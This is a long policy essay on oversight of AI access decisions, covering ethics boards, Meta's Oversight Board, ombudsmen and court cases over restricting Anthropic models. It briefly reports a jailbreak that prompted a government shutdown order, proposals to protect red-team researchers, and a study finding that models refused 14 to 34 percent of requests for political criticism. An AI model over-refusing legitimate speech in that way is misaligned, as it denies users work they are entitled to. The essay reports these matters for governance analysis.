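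The main penalty is the loss of federal money, so the government says it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work. Most IRBs have power for a similar reason, because researchers need their approval to get federal grants or to test drugs and devices for the US market. A frontier developer needs neither a research grant nor a drug approval, so an AI board would have to get its power from a new law or a binding contract with the developer.

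### What an AI board could borrow

A developer subject to an ethics board would have to write a protocol before restricting a model. In April, for instance, Anthropic could have set out what Mythos Preview could do that other models could not, why it chose its launch partners, who would lose out and what would end the restriction. An auditor could then check each claim, and an organisation denied access would know what to challenge.

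The power to require changes would be useful too. A board could accept Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos from the public but require it to give some foreign cybersecurity agencies access, with closer logging of their use. Continuing review would let the board check regularly whether the danger had passed. A yearly review would be far too slow for AI models, but a monthly one might work.

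Lay members could help choose recipients, which is not only a technical question. But research-ethics law guarantees them only a seat. In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, a survey of 28 such members, nearly three-quarters of those who replied saw checking the consent form as their main duty. An AI board should probably give its lay members a more substantial job, such as questioning the developer about the people it has left out.

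Two proposals adapt ethics review to AI, though neither deals with who gets access to frontier models. Drukarch and Viktorova, in *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, want companies to set up committees of technical experts, ethicists, lawyers and community advocates. Their guide, published by the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit with corporate members, would give these committees binding authority, including the power to halt a project at the planning stage. They cite the boards that Google and Meta created as evidence that a reviewer needs real power. Eto, Miller and colleagues, in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, propose a three-stage process to improve how existing IRBs review studies that use AI on people.

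### A fictitious medical device

The GAO tested the IRB system in 2008 and 2009 by inventing a medical company. Its investigators forged a researcher's medical licence, made up a device to help women heal after surgery and sent a vague protocol to three independent IRBs. An independent IRB is one that does not belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research.

None of the three boards questioned the forged licence. One approved the study unanimously after minor edits and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". It accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, although a search of the agency's online database would have cast doubt on this, and it never asked for the results of the supposed animal tests. The other two boards raised so many questions that the investigators gave up, and a member of one called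 the study the riskiest he had ever seen there.

The investigators also registered a fake IRB with the health department and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent this fake board plans for a trial involving surgery. ProPublica identified the board that approved the fake device as Coast IRB, which agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

The GAO's test shows how easily a false protocol can mislead a board that works only from documents. A third of all IRBs would not necessarily have failed, because the GAO had picked three boards with relatively light paperwork. An AI board would be just as exposed to a developer's selective test results, so it would need an outside evaluator or CAISI to rerun the tests before it voted.

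### Who pays the boards

Independent institutional review boards (IRBs) reviewed 25% of the US investigational drug research in the FDA's data in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the research that independent boards reviewed in 2021. Several experts told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that for-profit boards might approve studies quickly to please their clients. This concern is consistent with experiments on auditors paid by the firms they inspect. Other experts credited the investors with better-trained staff.

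University boards have conflicts too. In a 2015 survey the GAO cites, a quarter of the academic IRB members who reported conflicts of interest had voted on a study in which they had a conflict. University boards also tend to be slower. Two independent boards told the GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. Commerce lifted the June order after 18 days, before even the two independent boards would have finished a review.

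The US government does little to find out whether these boards work well. The United States has about 2,300 IRBs. The FDA inspected an average of 133 a year between 2010 and 2021, and the health department's research-protection office aims for three or four routine inspections a year. Neither had assessed how effectively IRB reviews protect participants, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure it. The GAO recommended looking for one, and the health department agreed. There is little evidence about the model's results after more than half a century, so anyone who wants to copy it for AI has to rely mostly on its design.

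### The harm of saying no

Institutional review boards (IRBs) exist to stop harmful research, and their rules focus on study participants. Patients who might have benefited from a rejected trial usually never know about it. A board can expect an investigation if it approves a deadly experiment, but may hear only from a disappointed researcher if it blocks a useful one. An AI board with the same habits would approve restrictions too readily, because restricting a model looks cautious even when it leaves a hospital unable to repair its software.

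The H5N1 case suggests that the right standard can reduce this bias. The NSABB presumed that research should be communicated openly unless it posed a significant, near-term risk of misuse or a danger too great for any benefit to justify. It also considered the risks of not sharing the research, and these helped change its recommendation. The 2026 policy is less flexible, because research that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function cannot get federal money, however large its benefits might be. An AI board would do better with the NSABB's presumption.

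The board would also need a different kind of power from an IRB. An IRB can stop a study by refusing approval, but a developer withholding a model isn't doing anything the board could stop. If the board objected to the terms of a limited release, the developer could respond by giving the model to nobody. In April that could have kept Mythos Preview from the organisations using it to repair critical software. The board should therefore let a limited release begin while it reviews the list of recipients, and use its powers mainly to add recipients.

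## Standing oversight boards and ombudsmen

Standing oversight boards and ombudsmen mostly start from a complaint about a decision already made, whereas an ethics board reviews a plan before or while someone carries it out. The roughly 70 companies kept from accessing Mythos in April had nowhere to send such a complaint.

The best-known standing board judges Meta's decisions about what people can post on Facebook and Instagram. Several of its members argued in 2026 that AI developers need a similar body.

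### From complaint to ruling

Facebook, now Meta, created its Oversight Board after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal and accusations that its carelessness had contributed to the massacre of Rohingya people in Myanmar. Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law, discuss how the board works and whether AI companies should copy it. It has 20 members from around the world. A typical case goes through five steps:

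1. A user objects to Meta's decision on a post and exhausts the company's own appeals. Under Facebook's early rules, the user then had 15 days to go to the board.
2. The board picks the cases it will hear from users' appeals and from those Meta refers to it, as Facebook's *Oversight Board to Start Hearing Cases* (2020) explains.
3. A panel of members checks whether Meta followed its own rules, and then whether those rules respect international human rights law.
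4. The other members can review the panel's draft before the board publishes its decision and reasons.
5. Meta must leave the post up or take it down, as the board decides.

The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. These recommendations aren't binding, but Meta has promised to answer each one publicly, within 30 days according to its *further asked questions*.

Facebook (now Meta) started its Oversight Board with an irrevocable $130 million and expected each case to take up to 90 days, including the company's response, according to TechYes' *Facebook oversight board launch date members moderation*. In an emergency, Meta can ask for a faster ruling, which should take between 48 hours and 30 days. If the co-chairs agree, a panel decides without the full board, and Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* confirms that the decision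 binds Meta.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, which pays for a separate company that contracts the board's members. Meta appoints the trustees. Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta had added enough money to fund the board through 2028. Meta cannot take back what it has paid in, so it cannot punish the board for a ruling by cutting this year's budget. But the members know that Meta can decline to fund the board for 2029.

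### The board's record

By July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and 300 recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are both board members, and the count is the board's own. It weights a small concession the same as a complete change of policy.

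Meta has obeyed the board's binding decisions even when compliance was risky. In 2023 the board told it to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Yoshino recalled on the podcast that members were anxious because Hun Sen could have expelled Facebook from the country. Meta took the video down but refused to follow the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts.

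Yoshino nevertheless thinks the recommendations have done more good than the rulings, since many rulings correct obvious mistakes. Meta often reverses itself as soon as the Oversight Board selects a case, and the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes a category of short "summary" decisions for these reversals. The recommendations address why the mistakes happen, and they led Meta to label manipulated media and to tell users which rule they had broken.

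The most informed outside assessment of Meta's Oversight Board comes from Kate Klonick, a law professor who watched its creation from inside the company. She said on a podcast that the board's recommendations had mattered more than she expected, and that it was now valued by many campaigners who had doubted it and by senior Meta staff who had once tried to kill it. She also rejects the common complaint that the board hears only a tiny share of appeals, on the grounds that Meta is usually happy to correct individual errors. Her assessment relies on many private conversations rather than measured results. The support from Meta's staff is also hard to interpret. Klonick says the policy team likes the board because it does difficult thinking for them, but a company might be just as fond of a reviewer that rarely got in its way.

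Other outsiders think the board has failed. In January 2025, Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without the board's input. The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which has more than 250 members, called on the whole board to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. In Fast Company's *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?* (2025), a spokesperson for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a campaign group, said that members of Meta's board had been "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized". The 75% figure does not rebut this criticism, because it covers only the questions on which the board made a recommendation.

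### Who sets the remit

Meta wrote the documents that define its Oversight Board's powers. It agreed to obey the board's rulings on individual posts but kept the final say on everything else, including whether to have fact-checkers. The board would like to work for other companies too, and some AI developers have privately shown interest, but Meta has so far declined to allow this, according to AINauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*.

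An AI developer could limit its board in the same way. Anthropic, for example, might let a board rule on rejected applications for its hacking tools but not on the decision to withhold a model. The company could then have an excellent record of complying with the board's rulings, even though the board never considered its most important access decision.

Google's AI ethics council, a group of eight outside advisers announced in March 2019, had even less protection. Google abolished it about a week after the announcement, before it had met, because employees and others objected to two members, the president of a conservative think tank and the head of a drone company. Fixed terms and a funded trust would have made the council harder to abolish, but they would not have made its members acceptable to the staff. Google would probably have needed to consult people before choosing the members to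 gain that acceptance.

Axon, which makes Tasers, had an AI ethics board that lasted three years. In 2022, without first consulting the board, the company announced a plan to put Taser-equipped drones in schools. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned, using one of the few forms of leverage an advisory board has over a company.

### The case for a board over AI developers

Yoshino and Lemos were responding to Amodei, who had written that the industry should look for stronger forms of self-governance. They argue that legislation is necessary but slow, and that a company can set up an independent body sooner. The body they describe would have:

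- funding that the company cannot take back
- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms, whom the company could remove only for cause
- standards that the company cannot change when they become inconvenient
- published decisions with reasons
- a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

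They consider Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative but complain that its governing agreement is secret and its trustees serve only one-year terms.

Another board member, Nossel, is more concerned with users. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she examines the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its models to have. She finds no right of appeal, remedy or outside review for a user whom the model treats badly. She wants companies to explain decisions that materially affect people and to give those people a way to contest them. She was writing about the model's answers, but her argument applies at least as well to a refusal of access, which affects a hospital's security team far more than one bad answer would.

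On October 1 the Oversight Board sent AI companies an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the letter called for reviewers who have varied backgrounds, are independent of the companies they oversee, and do not work in isolation. The board has an interest in the matter because AI companies could become its clients, but its members also know better than most people which promises are easy for a company to keep.

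Yoshino doubts that companies would share a board. When Meta's Oversight Board approached other platforms, they thought it was too closely tied to Meta and worried about confidentiality. They also had less reason to join because they could read its published opinions for free. He would have preferred a board funded by the whole industry from the start, though he would not want a single body to have all the authority. For access decisions, a shared board could compare how Anthropic and OpenAI treated the same applicant. But it would also hold the secrets of direct competitors, who would have even more reason to worry about confidentiality than the social media companies did.

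It is unclear why a developer would agree to such oversight. Klonick said TikTok and other companies considered setting up boards but decided against it because their reputations weren't suffering as badly as Meta's. Yoshino expects AI companies to wait for a crisis of their own before they set up boards.

### A body that judges answers

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body that needs much less from the companies. It would ask each developer three questions. Who inside the company can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

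An acceptable answer would need a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power, used or tested by the company, to stop the system. A company that had never used or tested this power could say so. The body would publish the answers, say which ones met the standard, and print each company's reply beside the verdict. It would not test models or have the power to stop anything. The paper separately proposes placing supervisors with that power inside the developers.

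The body would have five to seven members with three-year terms, and only their colleagues could remove them. No company or fund under review would have a seat. Developers and investors would pay into a common pool, with no contributor providing more than 20%. The body would need two years of funding before publishing its first judgement, and would dissolve if nobody had taken part after two years. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

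All three questions are about whether somebody can say no. A developer that withholds a model has already said no, so it could present an excessive restriction as proof of good control. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a similar danger, that of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients. The same format would suit access decisions if the body also asked who can end a restriction and by what date they must reconsider it. Anthropic would fail on that point because its November pause has no date for reconsideration.

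### From visible posts to secret capabilities

Members of Meta's Oversight Board can look at the post they are judging. The evidence was similarly open when the board studied AI models in July 2026, because anyone with access to the same models could check the results. The board asked several models to write material critical of political leaders and governments. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (Oversight Board, 2026) reports that the models refused an average of 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about countries with restrictive laws.

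Nobody could have checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview this way in April, because the only outsiders with access to the model were those Anthropic had chosen. A board of lawyers and human rights experts would have needed an evaluator such as METR to test the model for it. Yoshino says even Meta's board has only a "keyhole" view of the company. This limited view would matter more at an AI developer, because a dispute over withholding a model is largely about what the model can do.

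Other parts of the board's work would transfer more easily. The board investigated cross-check, a system that gave posts by certain high-profile users an extra review before Meta removed them. *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, reports that the board found Meta was favouring these users and made more than 32 recommendations. A list of trusted partners for an AI model raises much the same question of who gets special treatment and why. The board has also urged Meta to tell users when it blocks content because a government asked. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have had to tell the 70 companies in April that the White House had objected to their access.

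Human rights law would help with some of these decisions. It allows governments to restrict expression only by law, for a legitimate purpose, and no more than necessary. A board could apply the last part of this test to a restriction on a model and ask whether a filter would have been enough. The law gives much less guidance on whether a hospital should get access before a bank. For that, the developer would need to publish criteria that the board could hold it to.

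The board's binding power would also have to be narrower than the power Meta's board has over posts. If Meta's board wrongly restores a post, Meta can take it down again, although some harm may already have happened. A mistaken release of a dangerous model would be much harder to undo, so the board could order a developer to reconsider an application under its own criteria, but should only advise on general release. A company's board gets its authority from the company, so it could not overturn a government order like the one in June.

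### How an ombudsman differs

Meta's board takes a few cases and uses them to improve policy for everyone. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates individual complaints and recommends remedies but usually cannot order them. A well-documented example is Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman, whose powers come from the Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967.

Members of the public can complain if they think a government department has treated them unjustly through maladministration, which includes bias, unreasonable delay and failure to follow proper procedures. They send the complaint through a member of Parliament, normally within 12 months. Complaining is free and does not require a lawyer.

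The ombudsman can demand documents and testimony from ministers, officials and anyone else with relevant information, with the same powers as a court. Departments cannot refuse by citing official secrecy, though Cabinet papers are exempt. A minister can forbid the ombudsman to disclose a document if publication would endanger the state, but the ombudsman can still read it and use it to reach a conclusion. A company that suspected officials of excluding it unfairly could therefore have the ombudsman inspect evidence that the company would not be allowed to see.

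If a department refuses to put an injustice right, the ombudsman can send Parliament a special report but cannot force the department to act. In 2006 the ombudsman, Ann Abraham, found that misleading official information had led people to believe their workplace pensions were safer than they were. Ministers rejected her main findings, and some of the pensioners went to court. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2008 that a minister needs good reasons to reject an ombudsman's finding, and cannot do so merely because he prefers his own view. By then the government had promised to restore most of the lost pensions.

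### A forum for people refused access

An ombudsman would suit applicants for AI access because most of their complaints would be about how the developer handled their applications. For example, an applicant might complain that the developer didn't apply its published requirements, accepted a similar organisation with weaker security, gave no reason for a refusal, or left the application unanswered for three months. The ombudsman could settle such complaints from the files without deciding how dangerous the model was. The usual remedy would be for different staff to reconsider the application and explain what the applicant would need to change.

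A law could give the ombudsman access to both the developer's files and the government's. This would have helped the 70 companies in April, since Anthropic and the White House both had a part in keeping them out, and a voluntary ombudsman at Anthropic could have seen only Anthropic's files.

Copying the British ombudsman law word for word would not work. It excludes action taken to protect the security of the state, which is the reason governments usually give for restricting a model. It also prevents the ombudsman from questioning the merits of a discretionary decision made without maladministration. An ombudsman with the same limits could do little if Anthropic consistently applied a foolish rule, such as accepting only companies with more than 10,000 employees. An oversight board could recommend a better rule, so the two institutions would work well together. The ombudsman could handle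 individual complaints and refer those that revealed a policy problem to the board.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) warned that AI developers could sue people who tested their models for dangerous flaws, or suspend their accounts. It proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and reported flaws responsibly. It also proposed that independent reviewers assess applications for research access, so that companies could not choose their own critics. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

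The legal part of the proposal has made some progress. In early 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt not to sue over good-faith AI research. However, the promise does not entitle researchers to an account. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI research from a ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms. Developers have largely kept that control. Anthropic, for example, still decides for itself who gets its hacking tools.

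## Courts

A court can cancel an unlawful government decision and punish officials who disobey. Britain's ombudsman can demand evidence as a court can, but a department can refuse to act on the findings. US federal judges serve for life and Congress cannot cut their pay, so they can rule against a president or a powerful company without risking their jobs or pay. They normally give public reasons, and a higher court can correct their mistakes. The courts already exist, so nobody has to wait for Congress to create them.

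Two disputes over restrictions on frontier models or their developers reached federal courts in 2026. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued over the June order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Grounds for a lawsuit

Someone harmed by a government restriction can argue that no law authorised it, that officials imposed it without fair notice or a fair hearing, or that they imposed it to punish a critic. A judge can often decide these points without settling how dangerous the model is.

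A developer's own decision to withhold a model is much harder to challenge. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, as the Supreme Court held in United States v. Colgate in 1919. The constitutional rights to free speech and due process limit governments, so a hospital that Anthropic refused in April could not have claimed a constitutional right to a fair hearing from the company.

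Courts can review a developer's refusal to provide a model on a few grounds. A customer can sue if the developer breaks a contract, though developers often reserve the right to suspend service. Civil rights law forbids companies from refusing a contract because of race. Antitrust law occasionally requires a monopolist to deal with a rival, but the Supreme Court has kept this duty very narrow, and Anthropic has strong competitors. None of these grounds would normally let a judge consider whether Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release.

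### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which barred US defence and intelligence agencies from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to allow all lawful uses. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

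Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with the company, then wrote a four-page memo justifying the label, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. A day later Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

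Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. It challenged his use of an older procurement law in a federal district court in California. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the other law, a 2018 supply-chain statute, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and must be filed within 60 days of the notice. The California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the measures on March 26. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law but agreed to hear the case quickly.

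On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that motive.

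The Pentagon could not support its claim that Anthropic posed a growing risk, largely because of its own documents. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions on Claude had been in place for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and given it only good feedback on the model.

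Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The memo warned that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it. Michael repeated the warning in a March 17 statement to the court but left it out of another a week later. If officials had shown Anthropic the memo before acting, the company could have corrected the mistake.

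The procurement law also fit the case poorly. It covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin read this to mean secret interference rather than open disagreement over a contract. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he named none in his letters. Lin decided to cancel the designation under that law and bar agencies from enforcing the measures, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

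Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that such manipulation requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude does each time it trains a new version. It treated the lack of advance notice as harmless because Anthropic had since been able to respond and had not succeeded. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

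Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms, and warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts applied different definitions, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts' accounts of the motive are much harder to reconcile. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why Hegseth told military suppliers to end even unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin had to consider that order, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal exclusion.

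The label under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government had appealed against Lin's March order, and ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the August ruling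 too.

### Legion's case against the June order

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, whom the June 12 order barred from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 23 the company sued in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

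Legion argued that the order went beyond every law that could support it. The government had cited the Export Control Reform Act, which may not cover hosted models. Legion also addressed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents broad power over foreign transactions. The Berman Amendment, an exception to the act, bars them from using that power to restrict the exchange of information and informational materials. In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exception to block restrictions on TikTok. Whether it protects access to an AI model is an open question, and it would matter only if the government invoked emergency powers instead.

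Rasser thinks Legion's most important argument is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. In February the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in a decision that Rasser says centred on this doctrine. The government could reply that the tariffs affected the whole economy, while the June order affected two models from one company. But the power the government claimed would let officials cut off foreign access to any American model.

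Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and it is unclear what has happened to the case since. Courts normally dismiss a case when a ruling would no longer make a practical difference, and cancelling an order that Commerce had already lifted would do little for Legion. But a defendant that seeks dismissal because it has stopped the disputed conduct must show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. Lin applied this rule against the Pentagon. Legion could point out that Commerce has not renounced the power it used in June. The government could answer that Anthropic has since fixed the particular jailbreak.

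### The export-law exemption

Lin relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people ask a court to cancel a federal agency's arbitrary or badly reasoned decision. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from that review. Lin's findings that the Pentagon had ignored milder measures and given a false reason would therefore have been hard to use against the June order.

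Someone challenging an export order can still claim that it violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute. The second claim rarely succeeds. For example, Commerce blacklisted Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that the act did not allow blacklisting on human rights grounds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit held that Esquel would have to show an obvious violation of the law and was unlikely to do so.

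Commerce's earlier opinions on cloud computing support Legion's view that using a hosted model is not an export. But a judge might let the order stand even after finding the government's interpretation slightly worse than Legion's, because the government would not have been obviously wrong.

### Who can sue

A plaintiff must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Legion has a good claim to standing because the order directly barred its Canadian staff. A company with only American staff would have a weaker claim because the government could blame its injury on Anthropic's decision to shut the models down for everyone. However, Anthropic had no practical way to exclude only foreigners.

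Informal pressure is harder to challenge. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed claims by social media users who said officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The users had not shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals, or that it was likely to cause more. Any of the 70 companies that Anthropic wanted to add to Glasswing in April would have the same difficulty proving that the White House's objection kept it out, because Anthropic itself had closed the model to the public and eventually admitted about 150 new organisations.

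### Deference on national security

Judges know less than the military and intelligence agencies about foreign threats, and a wrong ruling could lead to deaths. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the risk of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. In September the majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" with Anthropic instead of investigating each use of Claude.

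Lin accepted that the government deserved deference but quoted a Supreme Court warning against "abdication of the judicial role". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao as saying of the technology at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, "This is a fundamental black box". Rao suggested that this could justify the Pentagon's concern. Lin thought it was not enough, because every other developer's models are black boxes too. Lin's argument is stronger, since a risk common to all AI models does not explain why the Pentagon singled out one supplier.

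Secrecy can prevent a court from deciding a case. The government defeated a patent and copyright suit over object-identification software by invoking a national security privilege, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*. A developer with a strong case against a restriction could lose in the same way if the central evidence came from a spy.

### The right to answer the evidence

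Lin relied on Ralls v. CFIUS, an earlier dispute over national security and secret evidence. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks, reviewed the purchase, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Congress had barred courts from reviewing such presidential decisions.

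The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that it could still examine the procedure. It held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it before losing its property. Ralls had no right to see classified evidence, and the court did not question the president's view of the danger. Ralls and the government settled the following year.

The court applied the same principle this August to Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The government must give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply, unless it can show a particular need for urgency. In June, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. If Amazon's report was unclassified, Anthropic could have asked to see it and replied with its tests on other models.

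The government's best argument would be that it had to act urgently. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude the company first and hear its response later. The right belongs only to someone with a legal interest to lose. Ralls owned wind farms, and Legion could at least argue that it had contracts. A foreign hospital that had never had access to Mythos would probably have no such claim.

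### Models and free speech

Export licensing has already led to a constitutional dispute over software. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classed encryption software with weapons and told him he needed a licence. He argued that this was a prior restraint, a government control on speech before publication. A district court agreed in 1996 that his source code was speech. By 1999 the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing rules, and a Ninth Circuit panel struck them down that year in Bernstein v. Department of Justice.

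The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that an application that went up to the President had no deadline, and that a rejected applicant could not go to court. The first two objections would also apply to the June order, and the export-law exemption still blocks most court challenges.

The 1999 ruling is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it later that year when it agreed to rehear the case before more judges. The government relaxed the encryption rules before the rehearing. The district court dismissed the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. Legion's case could also end without a ruling on whether the restriction was lawful.

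Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models, because engineers write and discuss them, but probably does not protect a model's weights, which are closer to instructions for a machine. They expect courts to treat text that someone writes with a model as that person's protected speech, but not to give the model its own speech rights.

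They mainly discuss approval regulation, under which developers would need a government licence to train or release certain models. They conclude that courts would probably allow it as an administrative restraint with procedural safeguards, even if the First Amendment applied. Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

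Mark and Scher see little risk from due process claims, but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They consider administrative law the greatest obstacle, because Congress would have to pass a law giving an agency clear authority, and the usual rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. They favour approval regulation, so they may be too optimistic about how courts would receive it. Their point about Congress is harder to dismiss, because such a law would also make a restriction less vulnerable to the arguments Legion used.

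### Judicial review in Europe

In *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Constantin (2026) writes that the dispute could not take the same form in Europe. EU countries keep responsibility for their own national security, so a supplier excluded by a defence ministry would normally sue in that country's courts. The EU's courts would hear a challenge to an order that the European Commission issued under the AI Act.

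A developer would have two months to bring such a case. It could argue that the Commission lacked authority, broke an essential procedural rule, misused its powers or otherwise violated EU law. Judges usually defer to the Commission on complex technical questions unless it has made a manifest error, but they can use their own judgement to cancel or change a fine under the AI Act.

EU courts have been less willing than American ones to accept reasons they cannot check. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen on suspicion of financing terrorism. It held that to uphold a freeze, judges must find enough evidence for at least one of the stated reasons. If an authority withholds evidence even from the judges, they must decide without it. But customers would find it harder to sue than in the United States, because they must generally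 show that the Commission's decision affects them individually. A company like Legion would be one of many customers in the same position.

### Reviewing another body's work

Lin did not need to understand how Claude works to see that Hegseth's letters to Congress did not name any less intrusive measure, or that the required risk assessment had come from the wrong official. Congress had told the Pentagon what to do and what to write down, so she could compare the record with the law. A judge reviewing the June order would have had little to compare, because Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger and export law did not require the kind of explanation Lin looked for.

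Courts would be most useful after a specialist body had tested the claim and written down its reasons. A judge could then ask whether that body had tried the jailbreak on other models, let the developer answer the unclassified evidence, and considered a filter before ordering a shutdown. For this to work, Congress would have to allow ordinary judicial review of AI restrictions, including those made under export law. It should also specify which customers can sue.

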